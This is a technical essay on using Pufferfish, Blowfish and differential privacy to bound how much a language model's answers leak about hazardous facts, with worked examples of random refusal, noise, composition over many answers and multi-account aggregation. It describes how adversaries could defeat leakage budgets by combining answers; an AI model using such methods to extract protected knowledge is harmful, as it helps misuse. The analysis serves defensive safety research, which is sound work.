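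The table compares randomised refusal, noise and coarser answers under the same limit. Each method leaks an average of 0.05 to the adversary who lacks only the third setting. The percentages show how often a user who asks for this setting receives each kind of reply.

| Method | Right setting | Right pair, such as "C or D" | Wrong setting | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusal | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 96.4% |
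| Coarser answer, with random refusal | 0 | 14.4% | 0 | 85.6% |
| Noise | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0 |

Noise gives the right setting 11 times as often as random refusal, but it makes a false statement in three out of five replies. Coarser answers work poorly here because there are only four options. If the setting had 1,000 possible values, naming the right tenth of the range would leave 100 candidates and leak 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.02, so the system could give the coarse answer every time. Coarse answers are therefore best for fine-grained quantities. For a short list of unordered options, random refusal is the better choice if false statements are unacceptable.

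### Average leakage against worst-case leakage

The three methods in the table leak the same amount on average, but their worst outcomes are very different. The adversary's belief in any option is at most 40 percent after a noisy reply, but reaches 100 percent after a real answer under random refusal. If 1,000 such adversaries each asked once under random refusal, about 36 would obtain the complete route.

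Pufferfish distinguishes these cases because it limits every possible reply separately. The noisy mechanism satisfies it with an ε of about 0.7. Random refusal, like any mechanism that sometimes reveals the whole secret, does not satisfy it at any ε. Nuradha and Goldfeld also give a looser form of Pufferfish with an added allowance, δ:

P(reply | s₁) ≤ e^ε × P(reply | s₂) + δ.

Here "reply" means any set of possible replies. For the choice between C and another option, random refusal satisfies this inequality only if δ is at least t. The designer would have to set δ to 3.6 percent. In effect, δ measures how often the guarantee may fail completely.

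Information censorship is also one-sided. It limits growing confidence in the right route but not in a wrong one, while Pufferfish limits both, so information censorship lets a system give more corrections. Suppose the system truthfully says that the third setting is not A, which leaves the adversary with three of four candidates. Belief in the right one rises from 25 to 33 percent, a leakage of 0.10. A system with a limit of 0.05 could give this correction about half the time, but Pufferfish, with every pair of options protected, would never allow it.

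Initial beliefs matter much more in information censorship than in Pufferfish, whose limit holds for any odds short of certainty. Under information censorship, the users who start out most wrong have the most to learn. Suppose an adversary is 97 percent sure of option A and gives each of the others 1 percent. If the answer is C, the adversary gains ln 100, or 4.6 nats, by learning it, and t falls from 3.6 to 1.1 percent. If the set of priors includes some that give the truth an arbitrarily small chance, the worst-case gain has no upper limit and the system can never answer. The designer therefore has to decide how badly mistaken a user might be, which Pufferfish does not require.

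Glukhov and colleagues drew more on Nuradha and Goldfeld's average-case version of Pufferfish than on the original. Their measure would be ordinary mutual information if they added up the terms for all possible answers instead of only the dangerous ones. They also based their theorem about multiple answers on results by Nuradha and Goldfeld.

### Who bears the cost

Glukhov and colleagues prove two theorems about how much such a limit reduces a system's value to honest users. The simpler one covers random refusal and shows that, if a refusal is worth nothing to an honest user, the system's expected value falls to a fraction t of its former value. At t = 3.6 percent, the user loses more than 96 percent of the expected benefit on every question to which the designer applies the rule.

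The designer could apply the rule only to questions related to the process, so that people who ask about rivers get normal service. But the designer would then need a list of the related questions, which is as hard to complete as the list of links between scientific facts. The pattern of refusals would also show users which subjects are sensitive.

The other theorem (Theorem 5.7) applies to any mechanism that meets the standard, however clever. It treats honest users as people who want to learn something, and measures what they learn by mutual information. This can be at most the sum of three quantities:

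- the limit ε;
- the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question if one knew the answer to the malicious one;
- the information that the reply gives about harmless answers to the malicious question.

The bound holds for every malicious question and every prior in the set, so the lowest total applies.

Suppose a student wants to know whether a textbook fact, F, is true and starts with even odds. A full answer gives ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. The malicious question is whether route 17 or route 42 works, also at even odds, and F agrees with the secret 90 percent of the time. Someone who knew the secret would still have 0.33 nats of uncertainty about F. With ε = 0.05, the last quantity is also at most 0.05, because the two routes are symmetrical. The student can therefore learn at most 0.43 nats, about three-fifths of a full answer.

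The loss depends on how strongly F correlates with the secret. At 60 percent agreement, the remaining uncertainty is 0.67 and the bound exceeds 0.69, so the bound doesn't restrict the student. At 100 percent agreement, the bound is 0.10, about a seventh of a full answer. No mechanism can do better for this student in that case, because learning F would be the same as learning the secret.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the bound and still be useful if the honest question has little to do with the malicious one, or if the replies make an adversary more confident of a harmless conclusion. When a question has one right answer, a harmless conclusion is a wrong one, so a designer who relied on the second case would be back to misleading people.

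The refusals therefore fall mainly on honest users whose questions are close to the hazard, such as students of the subject, people who work with the process, and those who study how to defend against it. The best-informed adversary in the set of priors determines how many answers they lose. If every user were a novice, the worst case would be 0.09 and the system could answer 58 percent of questions about a single setting. Including the adversary who already knows two settings lowers the share it can answer to 3.6 percent for everybody. If 1,000 people ask about the third setting and one is malicious, the system refuses about 964, nearly all of them honest.

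A provider that could verify its users' identities might give some of them exact answers and keep the strict limit for strangers. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only users whose answers come through the mechanism. But the guarantee would then depend on the verification, and on nobody sharing what they had learned.

### Existing methods for language models

As of October 2026, arXiv appears to have no paper that proposes protecting hazardous knowledge with Pufferfish or Blowfish, and none that directly extends the work of Glukhov and colleagues. Recent research on Blowfish, including work by Hu and colleagues, still concerns tables. The methods that limit what a language model's text reveals about particular secrets come from work on personal and business data.

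*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) protects sensitive words in a document that a model reads while it writes. A hospital might want the model to paraphrase a doctor's note without revealing the patient's name. A program marks the sensitive words, and the model predicts the next word of the paraphrase twice, once from the full note and once from a copy without the marked words. DP-Fusion mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving the full note as much weight as it can while keeping the mixture within a set limit of the probabilities from the redacted copy. It then draws the next word from the mixture. The user can set a different limit for each group of sensitive words, such as names or dates.

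Suppose the document states that the third setting is C. Without that statement, the model gives each of the four options a probability of 25 percent. With it, C gets 97 percent and the others get 1 percent each. If the distance limit is 0.1 (measured, as in Thareja and colleagues, by the Rényi divergence of order 2), the full document can have a weight of about 0.2. The mixture then gives C 39 percent and each wrong option about 20 percent. The text reads normally, but the setting is wrong three times in five. Such an error matters less for a patient's name, because a paraphrase with the wrong name can still report the symptoms correctly.

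DP-Fusion produced more fluent text than earlier methods of this kind, with one-sixth of their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. However, it protects only information in the document. *InvisibleInk* (2025) likewise concerns private information in the material a model is given, such as retrieved records. A hazardous fact may be in the model's weights, and nobody can make a redacted version of those by blacking out a few words. A developer could try using a second model, trained without the relevant documents, as the baseline. The mixture would then stay close to what the second model would have written, but anything that model could infer would remain unprotected. Thareja and colleagues also assume that revealing one group of sensitive words reveals nothing about another, which is seldom true of scientific facts.

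The work closest in spirit to Pufferfish is *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025). It considers a trading company that wants to train a coding assistant on its own software without revealing one team's algorithms to another. The company lists its secrets and marks the training examples that contain each one. For each secret, it also specifies the highest chance an adversary could have of guessing it before seeing the model and the highest chance the company will accept afterwards. It can set a strict limit for a valuable algorithm and a loose one for routine file-handling code.

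This is easier to interpret than ε. For 64 equally likely routes, a designer could require that the chance of naming the right one rise from 1.6 percent to no more than 10 percent. But the limit is again an average, so a training process could meet it with an 8.6 percent chance of producing a model that reveals the route completely, if it otherwise revealed nothing. The training method that Ganesh and colleagues propose is safer because it adds noise to every update of the model. It also chooses training examples so that no secret appears more often than its limit allows, which reduced the noise required by a factor of about eight in their tests.

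Ganesh and colleagues say that defining the secrets, and deciding which examples contain them, is perhaps the hardest part of using their definition. They suggest that a company could trace a secret through its software by checking which files import which others, and which teams worked on them. Citations could similarly help trace a secret through scientific literature, but they would miss a document that helps someone derive a synthesis route without citing any paper on it.

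They also justify the weaker guarantee by pointing out that the company that trains the model owns the secrets. The company has good reason to choose the limits carefully, because it loses its own advantage if it protects the secrets too little, and its own staff get a worse assistant if it protects them too much. A developer who sets a limit for a hazardous fact is in a different position, because a leak would mostly harm the public and a refusal mostly harms the users who needed an answer.

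## Adding up many answers

A limit on what one answer leaks gives little protection if a user can ask a thousand questions. A leakage budget needs a rule that turns the limits on separate answers into a limit on all of them together. In differential privacy, the rule is simply to add the epsilons. Pufferfish has no such rule in general, and a mechanism can leak nothing each time it runs yet reveal the whole dataset after two or three runs.

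### Zero plus zero

In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, researchers at Penn State University, including Pufferfish's co-inventor Daniel Kifer, illustrate the failure with a database of bits. Suppose there are three bits, 1, 0 and 1, and the value of each bit is a secret. Θ contains one adversary, who thinks that a fair coin determined each bit. On each run, the mechanism tosses a coin of its own and publishes one of two outputs:

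- The *comparison* output shows whether the second and third bits differ from the first, with 1 for "different" and 0 for "the same". For these bits it is (1, 0).
- The *parity* output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For these bits it is 0.

An adversary who sees the comparison output knows that the database is either 101 or 010. Every bit is 1 in one of these and 0 in the other, so the adversary still gives each bit a 50 percent chance of being 1. An adversary who sees only the parity output has four possibilities left, which are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each bit is 1 in two of them, so the chance is still 50 percent. Either output alone therefore has zero leakage. But 101 is the only database that fits both outputs, so an adversary who sees both knows all three bits.

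The first run produces one of the two outputs, and each later run has a 50 percent chance of producing the other. Revealing everything takes three runs on average, and ten runs are enough with probability 99.8 percent.

Facts in science often combine in this way, although the researchers call their examples pathological because nobody would design such a mechanism on purpose. Suppose a user thinks that routes 17 and 42 are equally likely to work. Theory links the answer to a measurement, but the user doesn't know the result or which route each result favours. The user's odds stay even if the system explains only that a high reading means route 17 works and a low reading means route 42 works, or if it reports only that the reading was high. A user who gets both answers knows that route 17 works.

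### Longer lists of secrets and priors

Another mechanism from the same paper has a very short list of secrets, so one might suspect that its designer protected too little. In the three-setting example, the only pair would be "the first setting is A or B" and "the first setting is C or D". The mechanism prints the working route and a random decoy from the other half of the 64 candidates. A single output leaves only two candidates but does not reveal which half contains the working route, so the leakage is zero. On the next run the mechanism draws a new decoy, and the route that stays the same is the one that works. Identifying it takes 2.03 runs on average.

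The designer could stop this attack by storing the decoy and printing it every time. A longer list of secrets would also forbid this mechanism, but it is not always enough. In the database of bits, for example, every bit was already a secret. The designer could instead pair each complete database with every other. The comparison output would then violate the definition, since it rules out six of the eight databases. For a language model, however, the same pairing would mean hiding every difference between any two possible training corpora.

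Adding priors close to the designer's best guess does not solve the problem either. Suppose the secret is whether a patient has cancer, and Θ contains every prior in which women make up 35 to 65 percent of people with cancer and 40 to 60 percent of people without it. The mechanism prints two descriptions, one of a patient with cancer and one of a patient without. One is true, and a coin toss decides the sex in the false one. For a woman with cancer, it might print "a woman with cancer, or a man without".

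One such output changes the odds of cancer by a factor of at most 0.6/0.35, or about 1.7, so the mechanism satisfies Pufferfish at ε = 0.54. But when the mechanism is run repeatedly, only the false description changes, and it does so as soon as the coin lands the other way. An observer therefore learns the secret after three runs on average.

These mechanisms all fail for the same reason. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's guarantee covers adversaries whose priors are in Θ. Seeing an output changes an adversary's beliefs about the rest of the data, and the new beliefs may lie outside Θ. If they do, the definition doesn't limit what the next output reveals.

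The epsilons do add up if Θ also contains every belief that earlier answers could produce. Given a secret, the probability of seeing two outputs is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second for someone who has seen the first. If the updated beliefs are in Θ, the definition limits both factors.

In the measurement example, the designer would have to include users who already know the reading. Those users need only the theory to learn which route works, so the system could not explain the theory exactly to anyone. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* rejects this remedy in general because Θ would have to include beliefs that the data's owner considers unrealistic, and the answers would become useless. That objection is weaker for a system that answers many questions, because its own answers make some of those beliefs realistic.

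### What adding up requires

The same paper derives a condition that mechanisms must meet for their Pufferfish limits to add up over any number of runs (Theorem 4). The theorem assumes finitely many possible datasets and outputs, but sets no upper bound on either number.

Take a discriminative pair (s₁, s₂) and any dataset D in which s₁ is true. There must be a set of weights β on the datasets D₁, D₂ and so on in which s₂ is true. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For every mechanism in the collection and every output ω, they must satisfy

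Pr(M(D) = ω) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D₁) = ω)^β₁ × Pr(M(D₂) = ω)^β₂ × …

The product on the right is a weighted geometric mean. If one dataset has all the weight, the condition is the differential privacy inequality for D and that dataset. Otherwise, it compares D with a weighted combination of several datasets.

The adversary's prior does not appear in this condition because the proof lets the number of runs grow without limit. Eventually the evidence outweighs whatever the adversary initially believed about the data, so only the mechanism's own randomness can still protect the secret.

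The mechanism for the three bits fails the condition. Let D be 101 and let s₂ be "the first bit is 0". The only database beginning with 0 that can produce the comparison output (1, 0) is 010, so 010 would need all the weight. But 010 has an odd number of ones, so it never produces a parity of 0, which 101 produces half the time. Therefore, no set of weights works for both outputs.

The researchers then claim a stronger result (Theorem 5) for designers who also want the limits to survive post-processing, such as merging two outputs into one. According to the theorem, the only inequalities left after discarding redundant ones are those that put all the weight on a single dataset. They conclude that mechanisms whose Pufferfish limits add up should satisfy differential privacy.

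The proof of this theorem appears to contain an error. It applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to terms with negative weights, which reverse its direction. A small example also counts against the theorem. Suppose D produces each of two outputs with probability 0.2, D₁ produces them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and D₂ with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. With equal weights, both geometric means are 0.2, so the blended inequality holds with equality at ε = 0. If the designer merges the two outputs, D produces the result with probability 0.4, and D₁ and D₂ each produce it with probability 0.5, so the inequality holds strictly. In general, merging outputs never breaks the inequality, because the geometric mean of two sums is never smaller than the sum of the two geometric means.

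Differential privacy may therefore not be the only way to get limits that add up. But Theorem 4 doesn't depend on the faulty step, and it alone rules out any mechanism that relies only on the adversary's uncertainty about the rest of the data.

### Why Blowfish answers add up

Blowfish avoids the problem because it compares complete datasets. Xi He and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if two mechanisms make their random choices independently and satisfy the same policy at ε₁ and ε₂, releasing both outputs satisfies that policy at ε₁ + ε₂. For two fixed neighbouring datasets, only the mechanisms' random choices are uncertain, so the bounds on the two outputs' probability ratios multiply and the ε values add. The theorem also holds if the second mechanism uses the first output, as a system must when a user asks a follow-up question.

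A Blowfish policy that protects each bit would forbid the mechanism for the three bits at any ε, because changing the first bit of 101 gives 001, which never produces the comparison output (1, 0).

Xi He and colleagues also prove that when answers concern separate groups of people, the total ε can be less than the sum of the values for each answer. If the only constraint is a known number of records, the total is the largest of those values. For example, if 40 laboratories had unrelated results, a system could answer one question about each at ε = 0.1 and the total would still be 0.1.

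Public constraints can remove this discount, because a change in one group may force a change in another. The discount survives if the designer can assign each constraint to a single group that it affects. That is impossible for the 40 laboratories that all name whichever route works, because changing the route changes every report. Their 40 answers at ε = 0.1 can therefore add up to a total ε of 4, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 55.

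### Rescaling a differentially private mechanism

A designer who needs Pufferfish's probabilistic links can still make the limits add up by starting from differential privacy. The influence curve, a(b), converts a differential privacy guarantee at ε_DP into a Pufferfish limit of b × ε_DP + a(b), where b is the number of entries set aside with the secret. Working backwards from a Pufferfish target of ε, the designer runs an ordinary differentially private mechanism at

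ε_DP = (ε − a(b)) / b.

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* proves that the total for several answers includes the term for distant correlations only once (Theorem 7). In the earlier chain of resting and active moments, one answer at ε_DP = 0.05 had a Pufferfish limit of 0.70. For 20 such answers, the designer can add the differential privacy epsilons first, which gives 1.0, and then convert the total. With b = 1 and a(1) = 3.58, the limit is 4.58, compared with 14 from adding the 20 Pufferfish limits. It is lower because the rest of the chain can reveal only a fixed amount about the protected moment, however many questions the system answers.

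If a designer wants a total of 1, the same calculation allows very little for each answer. The best value of b in the earlier table is 9, which leaves (1 − 0.30)/9, or about 0.078, for all 20 answers together. Each answer gets about 0.004, so a yes-or-no answer about one moment would be right only 50.1 percent of the time.

Earlier researchers had found narrower ways to make Pufferfish limits add up. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* recounts that Song and colleagues showed the limits add up for outputs of their Markov quilt mechanism, which adds only Laplace noise. Cao and colleagues allowed any differentially private mechanism, but only for Markov chains and a finite number of priors. Others analysed several outputs jointly, so a designer who adds a new kind of answer has to repeat the analysis.

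In 2011, Bhaskar and colleagues studied mechanisms that add no noise and rely entirely on the adversary's uncertainty. They proved that the limits add up if new data replace large parts of the old between questions. A hospital's records might come close to meeting this condition as patients arrive and leave, but a synthesis route never changes, so an old answer about it remains useful to an adversary.

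In their test on places visited in 77 countries, the Penn State researchers ranked the three most popular kinds of place in each country, which required several answers. They used the *exponential mechanism*, which chooses an item at random but gives items with higher scores a greater chance. They ran it three times per country, with a third of the privacy budget each time. The Markov quilt mechanism instead added noise to the number of visits to each kind of place and reported the three kinds with the largest noisy counts. The table shows how often each method put the right kind of place in the right position, without a margin for errors in the prior.

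| Total Pufferfish ε | Recipe, first place | Recipe, third place | Markov quilt, first place | Markov quilt, third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.0% | 58.5% | 36.3% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 72.5% | 46.4% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 82.8% | 60.8% | 43.0% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 92.1% | 83.4% | 62.0% |

Repeating the most popular places from the training period was right only 18.6 percent of the time, averaged over the three positions. The recipe also did at least as well as the Markov quilt mechanism on records of 11 kinds of activity from 151 people.

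The limits add up for both methods, so they don't explain the difference in accuracy. The researchers attribute it to the exponential mechanism, which suits rankings better than Laplace noise does, and they deliberately chose a kind of question that Song and colleagues had not studied. The experiment is still good evidence that an existing differentially private mechanism can give useful answers about correlated data. But it added up only three answers per country, and each one summarised many visits, so noise large enough to hide one visit barely affected the ranking. Noise large enough to hide a hazardous fact would make the answer useless, because the answer is itself the secret.

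### How long a budget lasts

In the three-setting example, the protected dataset is a single record that contains the working route. Each secret therefore determines the whole dataset, and the epsilons add under Pufferfish as well as Blowfish. If the designer pairs every route with every other, k answers at ε = 0.1 can multiply the odds between any two routes by at most e^(0.1k). For someone who starts with 64 equally likely routes, belief in the true one is then at most

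e^(0.1k) / (e^(0.1k) + 63).

The limit is higher for someone who already knows two settings and has only four candidates left.

| Number of answers | Limit, starting from 64 candidates | Limit, starting from four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 71.1% |
| 50 | 70.2% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.99% |

These are worst cases, and many mechanisms leak much less. Suppose a user repeatedly asks whether the working route is 17 or 42, and the system randomises each answer separately at ε = 0.1. Each answer is right 52.5 percent of the time. The leak would reach the limit for 50 answers only if all 50 were right, which has a probability of about one in 100 trillion. A user who asked 51 times and went with the majority would be right 64 percent of the time, and one who asked 1,001 times would be right 94 percent of the time. Differential privacy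 has sharper rules that use the rarity of the worst case to give a lower total, with a small probability that the leak exceeds that total.

But the answers are almost as useless to honest users. A designer who wants more accurate answers has to give fewer of them. The next table shows a total ε of 2, which corresponds to the 10.5 percent limit for a novice, divided among different numbers of yes-or-no answers.

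| ε per answer | Number of answers | Each answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 62% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% |

The budget also has to cover everyone who might share answers. If the system allows each account 20 answers at ε = 0.1, someone with five accounts can collect 100, and the limit for a novice rises to 99.7 percent. A single budget for all users would be safer, but a popular service would exhaust it almost immediately.

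A designer can save some of the budget by storing answers. If the system randomises its answer to a question once and gives the same reply to everyone who asks, the repetitions are post-processing and add no leakage. The total leakage then depends on the number of different questions rather than the number of users. But the system has to recognise reworded questions, because it will produce a fresh answer to any it misses. And if a stored answer is wrong, everyone who asks that question will get the same wrong answer.

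### When the parts leak less than the whole

Glukhov and colleagues have a separate rule for adding up their own leakage measure, p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are a user's belief in the dangerous answer before and after the conversation. Users can ask questions in separate conversations, so the rule assumes that the mechanism cannot take earlier answers into account. If the mechanism limits the average leakage of any single answer to ε, the average leakage of k answers is at most (Theorem 5.3)

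kε + the sum of the dependency terms for answers 2 to k.

Each dependency term measures how much someone who already knows the secret can learn about the earlier answers from a later one. Glukhov and colleagues point out that these terms are zero if the secret determines every answer.

In the three-setting example, the working route determines all three settings, so there are no dependency terms. For a novice, learning one setting leaks 0.09, learning two leaks 0.69 and learning all three leaks 4.16. If Θ contains only novices and users can ask about only one setting at a time, the theorem seems to limit the leakage from three answers to three times the leakage from one, or 0.26, but the actual leakage of 4.16 is 16 times that.

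The discrepancy comes from multiplying the logarithm by the final belief, p₁. Each setting makes the novice four times as confident in the true route, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the logarithm, for a total of 4.16 after three settings. But after the first answer the novice's belief is only 1 in 16, and multiplying by it reduces 1.39 to 0.09. The weighting therefore makes the early steps towards a dangerous conclusion seem to reveal almost nothing.

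The sum is correct in this example if Θ also includes people who already know the other two settings. For them, the remaining setting leaks 1.39, and three times this is 4.16. The difference matters for random refusal. With the earlier total limit of 1 for 20 answers, a designer who considers only novices would answer 58 percent of questions. A novice who divided 20 questions among the three settings would then have a 99 percent chance of learning the complete route, which is a leakage of about 4.1.

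A designer who includes the better-informed users would answer only 3.6 percent of questions. People who lack only the third setting and ask for it 20 times would then have an average leakage of 0.72, which is within the limit, but 52 percent of them would still obtain the route.

Including better-informed users does not always solve the problem. Suppose the system answers only two questions about the 64 routes: "Is it 17 or 18?" and "Is it 17 or 19?" Route 17 works, so both answers are yes. Either answer alone raises a novice's belief in route 17 to one half, a leakage of 1.73. For someone who already has one answer, the other leaks 0.69. The worst case for a single answer is therefore 1.73, but the two answers together leak 4.16, more than twice as much.

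The proof of Theorem 5.3 requires two conditions that would prevent this. The designer must average over all the answers the adversary considers possible, including those the system would give if another route worked. The designer must also count every route as dangerous, because the last step of the proof sums over all conclusions, not just the forbidden ones. The leakage is then ordinary mutual information, and the rule holds. For a novice, each of the three settings leaks 1.39, and all three together leak 4.16. In the example with two questions, each answer leaks 0.14 on average, and both together leak 0.24.

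These averages are small because both answers would be no for most of the 64 possible routes. But if route 17 is the one that works, the user identifies it with certainty. A designer concerned about one real hazard needs a limit that holds for the route that actually works, which an average over all 64 does not provide.

The dependency terms are useful when the secret does not determine the answers. In the measurement example, the theory and the reading each leak nothing about the route. But someone who knows that route 17 works can infer the theory from the reading, so the dependency term is ln 2, or 0.69, which is exactly what the two answers leak together. To calculate this term, however, the designer has to know that the two answers are related, and the term for the twentieth answer depends on all 19 before it.

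Noise makes this knowledge less important. If the system randomises its answers about the theory and the reading separately at ε = 0.5, the two answers together change the odds between the routes by a factor of at most 1.13. Even if the designer does not know how the two facts bear on the route, differential privacy limits the factor to e, or about 2.72.
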